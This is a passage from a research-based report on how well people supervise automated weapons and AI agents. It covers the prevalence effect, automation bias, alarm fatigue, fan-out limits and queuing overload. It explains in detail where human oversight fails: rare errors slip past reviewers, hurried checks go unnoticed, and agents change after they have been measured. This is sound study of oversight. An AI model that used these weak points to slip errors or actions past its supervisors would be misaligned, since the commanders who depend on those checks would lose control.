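Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked twelve observers to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of other objects on a noisy background. The observers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only one display in a hundred did. At the 1 per cent rate, each observer searched 2,000 displays, only about 20 of which contained a tool. Observers also decided much sooner that a display held no tool when tools were rare. The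 tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare is called the prevalence effect.

Haste explains only some of the misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes observers who get into the habit of pressing the "absent" key and sometimes press it too soon. If speed were the whole cause, people should also rush to answer "present" when nearly every display contains a target. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, reprinted the abstract of an experiment that tested this with simulated baggage. With a target in 98 per cent of the bags, observers raised more false alarms, consistent with a looser criterion for answering "present", but did not give that answer any faster. According to Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, the usual interpretation is that when targets are rare, people need more evidence to say that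 one is present and also give up searching earlier. Eye-tracking studies support the second part. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

Training does not remove the effect. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe had mammographers read the same cancers in two settings. The readers missed 30 per cent when the cases were scattered through their ordinary clinical work and 12 per cent when cancers were common, a difference that the difficulty of the cancers cannot explain. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) also found the effect in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. They gave the screeners five sets of bags, of which only the fourth held many threats. Hopkin, in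 *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports that detection improved in the fourth set and stayed better in the fifth, when threats were rare again.

A low average error rate can also hide kinds of error that almost never occur. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. The rarest items may also have been less familiar or harder to see. Even so, a reviewer who is good at catching a classifier's common mistakes, such as taking a tractor for a tank, may be poor at catching one that occurs once a year.

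A more accurate machine can be safer even though its supervisor misses a larger share of its errors. Suppose that the miss rates from the tool experiment applied to machine errors. If 500 of a machine's 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the reviewer would catch 93 per cent of the errors and let 35 through. If only 10 were wrong, the reviewer would let 3 through. The second machine is far safer, though most of the improvement comes from the machine. A commander who assumed that the reviewer would still catch 93 per cent of its errors would expect fewer than one to get through.

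Most attempts to help people find rare targets have had disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and his colleagues tried, including having people search in pairs and making them respond more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people detect more rare ones, but these bursts also increased false alarms. A looser criterion for reporting a target would produce both effects, and the tradeoff may still be worthwhile where a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

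Motivation has some effect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal, although a target's frequency affected performance more than its value. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports some success with both methods, but a unit could hardly mislead its own reviewers about their performance for long. Results for planted targets are mixed. They helped in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* but were no better than a second reader in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

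In all these studies, people searched for something visible. A wrong recommendation may look normal because the facts that make its label wrong are not on the screen. People reviewing recommendations probably also tend to stop looking early, but the percentages from these studies may not apply to them.

### A thousand recommendations

In a hypothetical example, a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. Reviewer A, the conscientious reviewer from the earlier table, misses 30 per cent of the wrong ones and rejects 5 per cent of the 980 sound ones.

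| | 20 wrong recommendations | 980 sound recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 14 | 49 |
| Accepted | 6 | 931 |

The reviewer catches most of the errors and accepts 95 per cent of the sound recommendations. Yet only 14 of the 63 rejections, or 22 per cent, are correct, because sound recommendations are so numerous that the 5 per cent wrongly rejected outnumber the errors caught.

Suppose someone investigates every rejection and tells the reviewer the result. The reviewer hears 49 times that the machine was right and that the objection wasted time or let a real target escape, and 14 times that the objection was justified. The six errors the reviewer missed may never come to light, so nearly all the criticism the reviewer receives is for objecting too much. A sensible person would respond by objecting less, and might come to trust the machine more than the evidence supports, which is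 automation bias.

A commander can make this worse by judging reviewers on overall accuracy. In the example, reviewer A makes 55 mistakes, of which 6 are misses and 49 are false alarms. With the same sensitivity but the criterion that gives the fewest mistakes, A would reject only about 7 items, of which 5 would be wrong and 2 sound. That reduces the total to about 17 mistakes, but three-quarters of the machine's errors now go through. If the commander instead counts a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm, A's best criterion would catch about 17 of the 20 errors but also reject about 136 sound recommendations. Whether a mission can tolerate so many depends on the harm a rejection does. Sending a building back for another day's surveillance may do little harm, while rejecting a correct warning of an incoming missile may get people killed.

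As the machine improves, the reviewer's objections look even less justified. If only 5 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the same reviewer would catch three or four of them and reject about 50 sound ones, so only about 7 per cent of the rejections would be correct.

### Frequent false alarms

The same arithmetic applies when a machine raises the alarm and a person has to respond. If emergencies make up 2 per cent of cases, and a system detects 70 per cent of them but also raises an alarm in 5 per cent of normal cases, 78 per cent of its alarms will be false. Staff who learn that most alarms are false may respond slowly or ignore them, a problem hospitals call alarm fatigue.

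Conklin and colleagues cite research in which 85 to 99.4 per cent of clinical alarms were invalid, and a report that intensive-care nurses may face 350 alarms per bed per day, or about one every four minutes. If both figures applied to the same bed, between 2 and 52 of the day's alarms would call for action. In 2015 Christopher Bonafide and colleagues studied video recordings from a children's hospital and found that nurses took longer to reach a patient when more alarms had needed no action in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so the nurses may have been slower partly because they were busier, but the result fits the idea that people learn from false alarms not to hurry.

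Conklin and colleagues also cite a survey of computer-security teams, who received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, took no action on 67 per cent and judged 83 per cent to be false. Vectra AI, which ran the survey, sells threat-detection software and so has a commercial interest in the problem. Ignoring a kind of alert that has always been harmless is a reasonable way to save time, but a real attack may produce the same alert. Conklin and colleagues imagine a submarine display that lists warnings about an out-of-date printer alongside signs of an intruder, and some warnings never clear because the crew cannot fix their cause at sea.

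### Long watches with little to do

A system that seldom calls for attention avoids alarm fatigue but may bore its supervisor. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports an experiment on how people behave under such conditions. Participants supervised a simulated boat and three aircraft, one of them armed, for four hours. Software planned the routes, and the participants approved its plans, identified targets and authorised attacks on hostile ones. They had only four targets to find, with a new one becoming available each hour. They sat in groups of three, each running a separate mission, and could talk, eat, read or use the internet. Hart obtained complete data from 30 participants.

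She had meant to compare three levels of workload by prompting people to review the plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. She measured workload as utilisation, the share of time a person spent busy with the system. The required tasks took only 1.9 per cent of the session, or about four and a half minutes, but people found themselves extra work, such as ordering more searches. They were busy for about 11 per cent of the session on average, regardless of how often the system prompted them.

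Video recordings showed that participants gave the screen their full attention for 34 per cent of the time, watched it while doing something else for 22 per cent, and ignored it for 44 per cent. Full attention declined over the first three hours and then levelled off. People who were more attentive tended to find and destroy targets sooner, though the correlation was modest and fell just short of statistical significance. Extra activity by participants helped with those tasks but was associated with worse tracking of targets the system had already found, because it interrupted the software's schedule.

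Low workload did not always harm performance. Hart compared her results with an earlier experiment on the same simulator, whose ten-minute sessions were much busier. In her quiet sessions, more than a third of participants destroyed every hostile target, which nobody had managed in the busy experiment. But five destroyed none, whereas everyone in the busy experiment had destroyed at least one.

Hart concluded that people can perform at least as well under low workload as under moderate workload. The comparison gives this only limited support, because her participants had two hostile targets to destroy in four hours, while the earlier participants had five in ten minutes. Participants also identified each target from a clear symbol on the screen, so the scores measure how well they stayed involved in the mission, not whether they would have noticed a plausible mistake by the software.

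The best performers coped with boredom in different ways. The winner gave the screen her full attention for 75 per cent of the session. The man in second place spent about two hours arguing about politics with another participant, but turned back to his mission about 42 times an hour. That was often enough for a simulation in which a vehicle took nearly an hour to cross the map. At an air-defence post with a forty-second review window and no audible alert, a supervisor who looked up at that rate, at even intervals, would see more than half of the new tracks too late to stop a launch.

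## How many machines or decisions one person can supervise

Each participant in Hart's four-hour experiment supervised four vehicles and was busy about 11 per cent of the time. By simple division, the same person could have supervised about 36, but only if no two vehicles ever needed help at once, the supervisor noticed every problem immediately, and each vehicle took no more work than before. These conditions seldom hold, and published limits vary widely. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, cite cases that range from two or three people controlling one robot to one person controlling 12 to 16.

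### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. The usual formula, which Dan Olsen and his colleagues developed for ground robots, uses neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). Neglect time is how long a machine performs acceptably alone. Interaction time is how long the supervisor then needs to bring it back up to standard. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) say that interaction time includes understanding the robot's situation, choosing an instruction and entering it.

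Suppose that a drone searches well on its own for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the supervisor's time. During the 120 seconds, the supervisor can attend to six other drones for 20 seconds each. Adding the original drone makes seven:

FO = NT/IT + 1 = 120/20 + 1 = 7

A supervisor with seven drones is busy every second, and each drone has to need help exactly when the supervisor finishes with the one before. In practice some drones will wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add waiting time (WT) to the interaction time. If each drone waits 20 seconds for attention, the limit falls to four:

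FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1 = 120/(20 + 20) + 1 = 4

Cummings and Mitchell offer this formula as a more cautious upper limit, not an exact prediction. It treats all the time a drone spends waiting as time the supervisor has lost. That is reasonable when the drone waits because the supervisor has not noticed it. But when it waits because the supervisor is helping another drone, the formula counts the same seconds twice, as waiting for the first drone and as interaction with the second.

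Both versions assume that the machines are similar enough for one pair of times to describe them all, and that their tasks are independent, so that helping one does not change what another needs. Whetten and colleagues point out a further assumption, that the supervisor returns to each robot exactly when its performance reaches the lower limit and leaves exactly when it is good enough. People rarely do this. The times are also hard to measure, because an experimenter cannot see when a person starts thinking about a particular robot.

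For weapons, a more serious weakness is that the formula does not account for whether a check is long enough to catch a mistake. A supervisor who cuts each check from 20 seconds to 5 raises the calculated fan-out from 7 to 25, even if 5 seconds is too short. Crandall and Cummings acknowledge more generally that shorter interactions are not always better.

### Where the waiting comes from

Cummings and Mitchell distinguish three reasons a machine waits for its supervisor. The supervisor may be working out what to do about it, busy with another machine, or unaware that it needs attention, which is a loss of situation awareness. They measured all three in an experiment with 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking enemy air defences.

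The aircraft flew themselves, and the participants changed the plan when something unexpected happened. Four groups of three people had different amounts of help:

- a schedule in a table of text
- the same schedule as a coloured timeline
- the timeline with the software's advice on avoiding busy periods
- control by exception, in which the software armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds

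Each participant completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 changes of plan and one with 13. Each session compressed a mission of several hours.

Aircraft waits averaged 82 seconds while a participant worked on the problem, 35 seconds in a queue, and 264 seconds when the participant had not noticed the problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one.

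With these delays included, the predicted capacity for the harder session fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the kind of help. The 36 per cent fall occurred under control by exception. The software had taken over arming and firing, but participants still had to adjust routes and deadlines, and they overlooked aircraft that needed attention.

Unexpectedly, people who received the software's advice spent so much time trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft, and long queues built up late in the session. Advice that people can act on at any moment may therefore add work, even when each suggestion is sensible.

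Each group had only three people, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few. To measure unnoticed problems, they recorded a loss of awareness whenever an aircraft needed help and the participant was doing nothing on the computer, although the participant may have been thinking about the problem. The experiment measured delay, so it cannot show whether the people with a veto would have stopped a mistaken attack.

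### The Tomahawk experiment

*Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) tested how many missiles one person could redirect in flight. In a simulation, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk cruise missiles. When an urgent target appeared, the participant had to choose a missile and send it there within a time limit, while also answering messages. Performance was significantly worse with 16 missiles.

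Later reviews disagree about what limit Cummings and Guerlain's experiment implies. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, put it at 16 missiles and note that this is similar to a limit of 17 aircraft in air traffic control studies. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, cite the same experiment for control of up to 12 vehicles. Since Cummings and Guerlain tested no number between 12 and 16, their result shows only that performance declined somewhere in that range.

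Participants in the Tomahawk experiment often chose a missile that was adequate but not the best available. Chen and colleagues relate this to a study of airline pilots, who decided faster and less accurately under time pressure because they did not use all the information they had. Choosing an adequate missile may be sensible when time is short. The equivalent shortcut in checking a target would be to accept a plausible label without looking for contrary evidence. The experiment did not test this, because participants only matched missiles to targets and did not have to judge whether the targets were genuine.

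Cummings and Mitchell cite the experiment as one of several in which people performed significantly worse once their utilisation passed 70 per cent. Performance can suffer even when a person has nearly a third of the time free, partly because the free time often comes when there is nothing to do, and several items arrive together later.

### Why queues form before a supervisor is fully busy

Mobility Engineering Tech's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes an approach that treats supervision as a flow of tasks waiting for a person. The simplest model of this kind shows how delay grows. Suppose that items reach one supervisor at random and that a review takes 30 seconds on average, so the supervisor can complete two a minute. If λ is the number arriving each minute and μ is the number the supervisor can complete, then:

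Utilisation = λ/μ

Mean time from arrival to decision = 1/(μ − λ)

Share of items taking longer than t minutes = e^(−(μ − λ)t)

With 1.4 items a minute, utilisation is 1.4/2, or 70 per cent. The mean time is 1/0.6, or 1.7 minutes, and the share taking longer than three minutes is e^(−1.8), or about 17 per cent. Other rates give these results:

| Items arriving per minute | Utilisation | Mean time to a decision | Items that miss a 3-minute review window |
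|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 1.0 minute | 5% |
| 1.4 | 70% | 1.7 minutes | 17% |
| 1.6 | 80% | 2.5 minutes | 30% |
| 1.8 | 90% | 5.0 minutes | 55% |
| 1.9 | 95% | 10.0 minutes | 74% |

Raising the arrival rate from 1.4 to 1.8 a minute adds less than a third to the work but triples the delay. At two a minute or more, the queue grows without limit.

The delay comes from irregular arrival and handling times. If 1.4 items a minute arrived at even intervals, about 43 seconds apart, and each took 30 seconds, none would have to wait. But in an attack, ten items might arrive together. The supervisor would finish six of them within three minutes and the other four too late. If nothing else arrived that hour, utilisation would be only 8 per cent, so a low hourly average can include a few minutes of overload.

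The effect of utilisation also depends on the review window. At 70 per cent utilisation, fewer than one item in 300 would miss a ten-minute window, but about two-thirds would miss the air-defence post's forty-second window. The 70 per cent threshold may be a useful warning sign for tasks like the ones where researchers found it, but it cannot be a general safety limit.

The model assumes that items arrive independently at a steady average rate and that review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that one supervisor takes the items in order, never tires or speeds up, and reviews even those whose window has closed. A trained crew would skip expired items and handle urgent ones first, so it might do better than the table suggests. But it might do worse in combat, where one event can trigger many alerts.

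Real supervisors also hurry. If the person facing 1.8 items a minute cut the average review from 30 seconds to 20, utilisation would fall from 90 to 60 per cent, and the share of items missing the three-minute window would fall from 55 per cent to about 3 per cent. A commander who saw only those figures would conclude that the overload had ended. But the figures would be the same whether the supervisor had learned to work efficiently or had stopped seeking evidence independent of the machine.

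### One commander and more than 100 robots

Research on swarms appears to contradict these small limits. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* reports the same conclusion. The evidence comes from OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA that tested swarms of small ground robots and drones in mock towns at army training sites.

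Adams and colleagues studied one of the two main OFFSET teams at its last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Two commanders, who usually took turns, controlled the swarm through a virtual-reality headset from a room where they could not see it. On 16 November, one of them sent out 103 different vehicles during a two-hour shift. Some were simulated, and they were not necessarily all moving at once. The next day the same commander had more than 100 vehicles working at the same time, but all were simulated because the radio network kept failing.

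One person could command so many vehicles because the commander seldom steered them individually. The team wrote a mission plan beforehand, and the commander started parts of it or issued orders called tactics, such as an order to survey a building. Software could choose the vehicles for a tactic, and each vehicle planned its own route. The opening plan on 16 November contained only eight tactics, each sending out several vehicles.

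To measure workload, Adams and colleagues had the commanders wear a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. A meter measured noise in the room. Every five seconds, software combined these readings into an estimate of overall workload, and a score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. The headset had no eye tracker, so the visual part of the estimate was an average from a model of another task. This is a serious gap, because Adams and colleagues expected vision to be one of the main demands on the commander. The noise meter failed during every shift, and they replaced the missing readings with random values from a distribution based on the valid ones.

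The software classified 377 of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about 3 per cent. At five seconds each, that is about 31 minutes in 17 hours. Overload made up 16 per cent of the estimates during the first 35 minutes on 16 November, when senior visitors were watching and the commander was trying to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. The longest unbroken period of overload in the exercise lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, longer than six of the air-defence post's forty-second review windows.

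Workload rose when the commander had to deal with problems the automation had not solved. On 16 November, vehicles blocked one another after a mass launch, and the commander wrote new tactics to free them. Workload also rose while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries. The longest period of high workload, on 17 November, occurred while the commander was creating tactics by hand and communications were failing. The other commander described feeling "red lined" when he could not trust the software to choose vehicles, because it might have picked a real drone instead of a simulated one and endangered the safety crew nearby.

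Some of the high workload readings may reflect stress, which also raises the heart rate. Adams and colleagues thought stress had inflated the physical part of the estimate on the visitors' day. The commanders usually rated their own workload lower than the software did, but they gave these ratings only about every ten minutes, and the experimenter missed one during a high-workload period because of a distraction.

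The study gives good reason to believe that a skilled person can direct a large swarm through group orders. The two commanders had worked on the project since 2017, helped to build the system and normally used the interface for three to eight hours a week, so their performance shows what experts can do. Other people replaced batteries, watched for danger and relayed messages. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team that divided the work among five roles, with a commander who planned the mission but did not directly command the vehicles.

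OFFSET did not test whether one person could judge each use of force. Printed tags, similar to simple barcodes, stood in for enemy fighters, civilians and explosives. A vehicle's software read each tag and looked up what it represented, which could trigger the vehicle's response. The commander did not have to decide whether someone was a fighter or a civilian. Adams and colleagues measured workload and reported that the missions succeeded, but they did not measure how often a commander caught a wrong identification.

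### Counting decisions instead of machines

The swarm and Tomahawk results conflict less than they seem to, because the number of machines is a poor measure of workload. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of swarm research, reports that workload can stay constant as a swarm grows if people control the swarm as a single unit. In one experiment it covers, people gave about the same number of instructions to swarms of different sizes.

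A commander who orders sixty drones to photograph a district makes one decision. If each drone finds a possible target and the rules require a separate judgment on each target, the commander has sixty more decisions to make, which would take half an hour at 30 seconds each. Swarm software can steer the drones without providing any of the evidence the commander needs for those judgments.

Porat and colleagues found a similar difference between two tasks. In a simulated control room, experienced military operators could efficiently monitor the technical condition of up to 15 aircraft, but could manage the missions and cameras of only up to three. The monitoring limit of 15 depended heavily on moderate automation and better tools. Before they had these, five operators each compared 13 readings per aircraft with a paper checklist, which took about five minutes per aircraft. Checking five aircraft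 would have taken 25 minutes, so a fault could go unnoticed for most of that time.

More autonomy does not always help. Porat and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Heath Ruff and colleagues in which people controlling simulated aircraft did better with control by consent than with manual control or control by exception. Manual control gave them too much to do. The weaker result for control by exception fits Cummings and Mitchell's finding that people overlook problems even when the software does most of the work.

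Porat and colleagues found that teams generally outperformed one person handling the same number of aircraft. But one person had an advantage when the tasks were similar or the search areas overlapped, because team members had to coordinate.

Whetten and colleagues asked 16 people working alone and 16 pairs to search for simulated bombs, and in some conditions mines, with small robots. In the bombs-only task, people working alone controlled 3.5 robots on average, compared with 2.2 for each member of a pair. When there were also mines to find, pair members answered 42 per cent more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone, and felt less time pressure. Whetten and colleagues conclude that controlling fewer robots need not reduce performance, and that spare capacity may be useful. But a pair found only about 31 mines on average, compared with 28 for a person alone. The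 researchers explain that the easy mines ran out, so the second person had little chance to contribute.

### What changes a supervisor's capacity

The table lists conditions that raise or lower the number of machines or decisions one person can handle. The ratings show how well the evidence supports that effect, which may differ from how well it supports the condition mattering in general.

| Condition | Effect on capacity | Evidence |
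|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Machines that work alone for longer leave time for others, though the supervisor may overlook their problems | Good: several simulator experiments compared levels directly |
| Independence of tasks | Machines that block or rely on one another create extra decisions, unless they can coordinate themselves | Fair: mainly models and observations from OFFSET |
| Arrival pattern | Items that arrive together wait longer, even when the average rate is low | Good for delay, which follows from the arithmetic; fair for its effect on people |
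| Clutter | Crowded or fast-moving objects take more attention, so people can follow fewer | Good in laboratory tracking tasks; fair for command posts |
| Ambiguity | Unclear items need more evidence and so more time | Good in short laboratory decisions; weak for capacity, since many studies used clear targets |
| Cost of error | A serious possible error justifies a longer check, which reduces the number of items | Weak: simulated missions have no real casualties |
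| Display | A good display makes problems quicker to find, while distracting advice can use up the time saved | Good that displays matter; fair on which design is best |
| Training | Practice shortens checks and helps people recognise familiar situations | Fair: many studies used experts, but few compared them with novices |
| Fatigue | Tired supervisors may respond more slowly and miss more | Good for long monitoring tasks; weak for the number of machines |
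| Team structure | Extra people share the work but need time to coordinate | Fair: results vary with the task |

The evidence is strongest for autonomy and display, because experimenters varied them and saw large differences in performance. Cummings and Mitchell also found significantly longer waits when plans changed more often. OFFSET provides only weak evidence about fatigue. On 16 November the commander's self-rated fatigue rose from 18 to 67 out of 100 in two hours, but most of the overload came near the beginning, when the visitors were there and the mass launch was under way.

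The effects of these conditions also combine. Suppose engineers measure a neglect time of 120 seconds and an interaction time of 20 seconds on an open training range, for a fan-out of 7. In a city, with the same machines and people, obstacles might cut the neglect time to 60 seconds, and unclear images might raise the interaction time to 40. Fan-out would then be 60/40 + 1, or 2.5. A unit that kept seven machines for each supervisor would have nearly three times the calculated limit.

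The studies also define "acceptable performance" differently. Cummings and Mitchell measured delay, Whetten and colleagues counted bombs and mines, and Adams and colleagues estimated workload. None tested how often a supervisor caught a plausible but wrong target. If checking a target properly takes several minutes, the limit for weapons supervision could be far below the figures in these experiments. It could also be higher for a narrow task with clear evidence, such as stopping interceptors whenever a friendly aircraft is known to be in the area.

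Researchers have long known that capacity figures from one setting do not apply well to others. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* notes that many experiments have measured how many aircraft one person could control in a particular setting, but that few predictive models exist. Crandall and Cummings add that testing every combination of mission, environment and team size would be impossible.

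One alternative is to estimate overload as it develops. *Dynamic Operator Overload* presents a model that predicts failures in real time from changing time limits and the supervisor's eye movements. The model worked well on variations of the original task, in which simulated aircraft took damage in hazardous areas if the supervisor neglected them. It may not work as well in combat, which differs from the simulation much more than these variations differ from each other.

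In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, a system in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and present commanders with options. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that such systems can increase the supervisor's load and leave less time to intervene. An agent that stores information between tasks may also behave differently from one week to the next, even if nobody updates it, so its neglect time could change after engineers have measured it. Richard and colleagues did not assess whether people can supervise such systems, partly because that would require experiments with human supervisors and a stable record of how the system performs.

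## Losing track of the machine and deferring to it

A supervisor with a short queue and plenty of time can still let a machine's error through. Sometimes the supervisor has lost track of the situation and sees nothing odd about the error. At other times the supervisor has good reason to doubt the machine but defers to it anyway.

Suppose a track labelled "ballistic missile" appears at an air-defence post just as friendly aircraft are due back from a mission. One supervisor has forgotten about the aircraft and sees no reason to question the label. Another remembers them and notices that the track is slow for a missile, but assumes the software is right and lets the system fire. The first supervisor needed a better picture of the airspace, but the second already had one and needed the confidence to act on it.

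Either failure can lead to the other. A supervisor who doesn't know what is happening has no grounds for overruling the machine, so deferring becomes the sensible choice. But if supervisors always defer, they have little reason to keep looking at the evidence, and they gradually lose track of the situation.

### Situation awareness

Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, divided situation awareness into three levels. For a supervisor watching a track, they would be:

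1. Perception: the supervisor sees the track's height, speed and heading.
2. Comprehension: the supervisor understands that these readings fit a friendly aircraft descending towards its base.
3. Projection: the supervisor expects the aircraft to turn towards the runway within a minute, which a missile would not do.

Researchers often measure situation awareness by pausing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking people what was on them, what it meant and what was about to happen. Someone can do well on the first question and badly on the other two.

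A supervisor also has to keep track of the machine itself. They may know where every aircraft is but forget that the weapon is in automatic mode, or not know what a particular command will do in that mode.

### The ironies of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several "ironies of automation" in industrial plants. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate every task they can and leave the rest to the operators. One of the remaining tasks is taking over when the automatic system fails. This takes more skill than routine control, but operators who rarely control the plant by hand lose that skill.

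Operators of automated plants also lose their feel for what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel. Someone who has to take over from a failed automatic system may not have that time, and a supervisor with a forty-two-second review window doesn't.

Monitoring is also difficult because engineers install an automatic controller to do a job better than a person can, and then ask a person to check its work. If the computer works faster than the person or uses more information, the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

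Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. They describe users who approve so many requests that they stop reading them closely, and software developers who assume that an agent will do what its plan says. Some of the evidence in this position paper comes from users' own reports. The paper gives good reason to expect the problems Bainbridge described to arise with AI agents, but it does not measure how large they are.

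### Taking over after a failure

In a 1995 experiment on planning car journeys, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested what happens when an automatic system stops working. They compared five levels of help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a problem. The levels ranged from no help to full automation. The expert system then failed, and people had to choose routes by themselves.

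People who had relied on the automation took longer to decide when they had to take over from it, a difficulty psychologists call the "out-of-the-loop" performance problem. Under automation, they still perceived the basic facts of the journey but understood less of what those facts meant. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had passively received information they would otherwise have worked through themselves.

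Operators may keep better track of events if they still do even one part of a task themselves. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), twelve professional pilots in a simulator had to engage targets while also watching for other events. They responded to those events faster when the computer found and identified the target and they released the weapon than when the computer did everything. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a study of 30 people, found that automating the execution of decisions helped while the system worked but made recovery harder when the system failed.

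In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that had compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at any of four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) or took over later stages. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1, if an outcome fell with every increase in automation, to +1, if it rose every time.

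| Outcome | Average tau | Probability of a result at least this strong by chance (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, while the automation worked | +0.51 | 0.05% |
| Main task, after the automation broke down | −0.34 | 3% |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 5% |
| Workload | −0.24 | 6% |

More automation tended to improve routine performance but worsen performance after a breakdown. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. The harm seemed most likely when the machine chose actions as well as analysing information. On that evidence, software that recommends which building to attack carries more risk than software that only shows what its sensors have detected.

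The evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence for benefit. Only nine of the experiments measured the main task after a breakdown. Five found that people did worse with more automation, two found no difference and two weakly suggested the opposite. The tests were also one-sided, so they could detect only an effect in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would double the probabilities, to about 6 per cent for performance after a breakdown and 10 per cent for situation awareness, and neither would meet the usual 5 per cent threshold. Tau also measures how consistently an outcome changes and gives little information about the size of the change, so a designer cannot use it to estimate how many seconds or errors a failure would add.

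Researchers also disagree about whether the effect occurs outside simple laboratory tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find it among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had not properly tested for it. In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with another researcher that teamwork and trust probably matter too, which would help explain why results from individuals don't apply directly to crews.

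In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues found that the highest level of automation in a simulated control room gave the most consistent performance. It also reduced people's perceived workload, even during disruption. However, disruption to the work doesn't test how people cope when the automation itself fails, and the automation may have helped them cope with the disruption.

This research has a further gap when applied to weapons. In the meta-analysis, a breakdown meant that the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand. A system that misclassifies a track keeps running and displays a wrong label that looks like all the others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between taking over from a failed system, detecting its errors, and rejecting wrong outputs while accepting right ones, and treats the last as the most demanding. A supervisor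 who has to catch misclassifications must at least detect errors, which experiments on automation bias test more directly.

### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in 1999. They had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation while keeping a marker on target. Half had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed a response and recommended what to do. The students knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

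Students using the aid responded correctly to 59 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without the aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of the same events. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though their gauges contradicted it.

The students were not experts and had nothing at stake, so the percentages may be very different for a trained crew. The experiment was also easier than a real review in one respect, because the students had a source of evidence they knew to be perfect, which a supervisor at an air-defence post rarely has.

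Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people made errors of commission for different reasons. Some did not fully check the evidence, some saw that it contradicted the aid but discounted it, and others looked at it without taking it in. A record of which screens a supervisor opened would reveal only the first. The third is a loss of situation awareness, although to an observer it looks just like deference.

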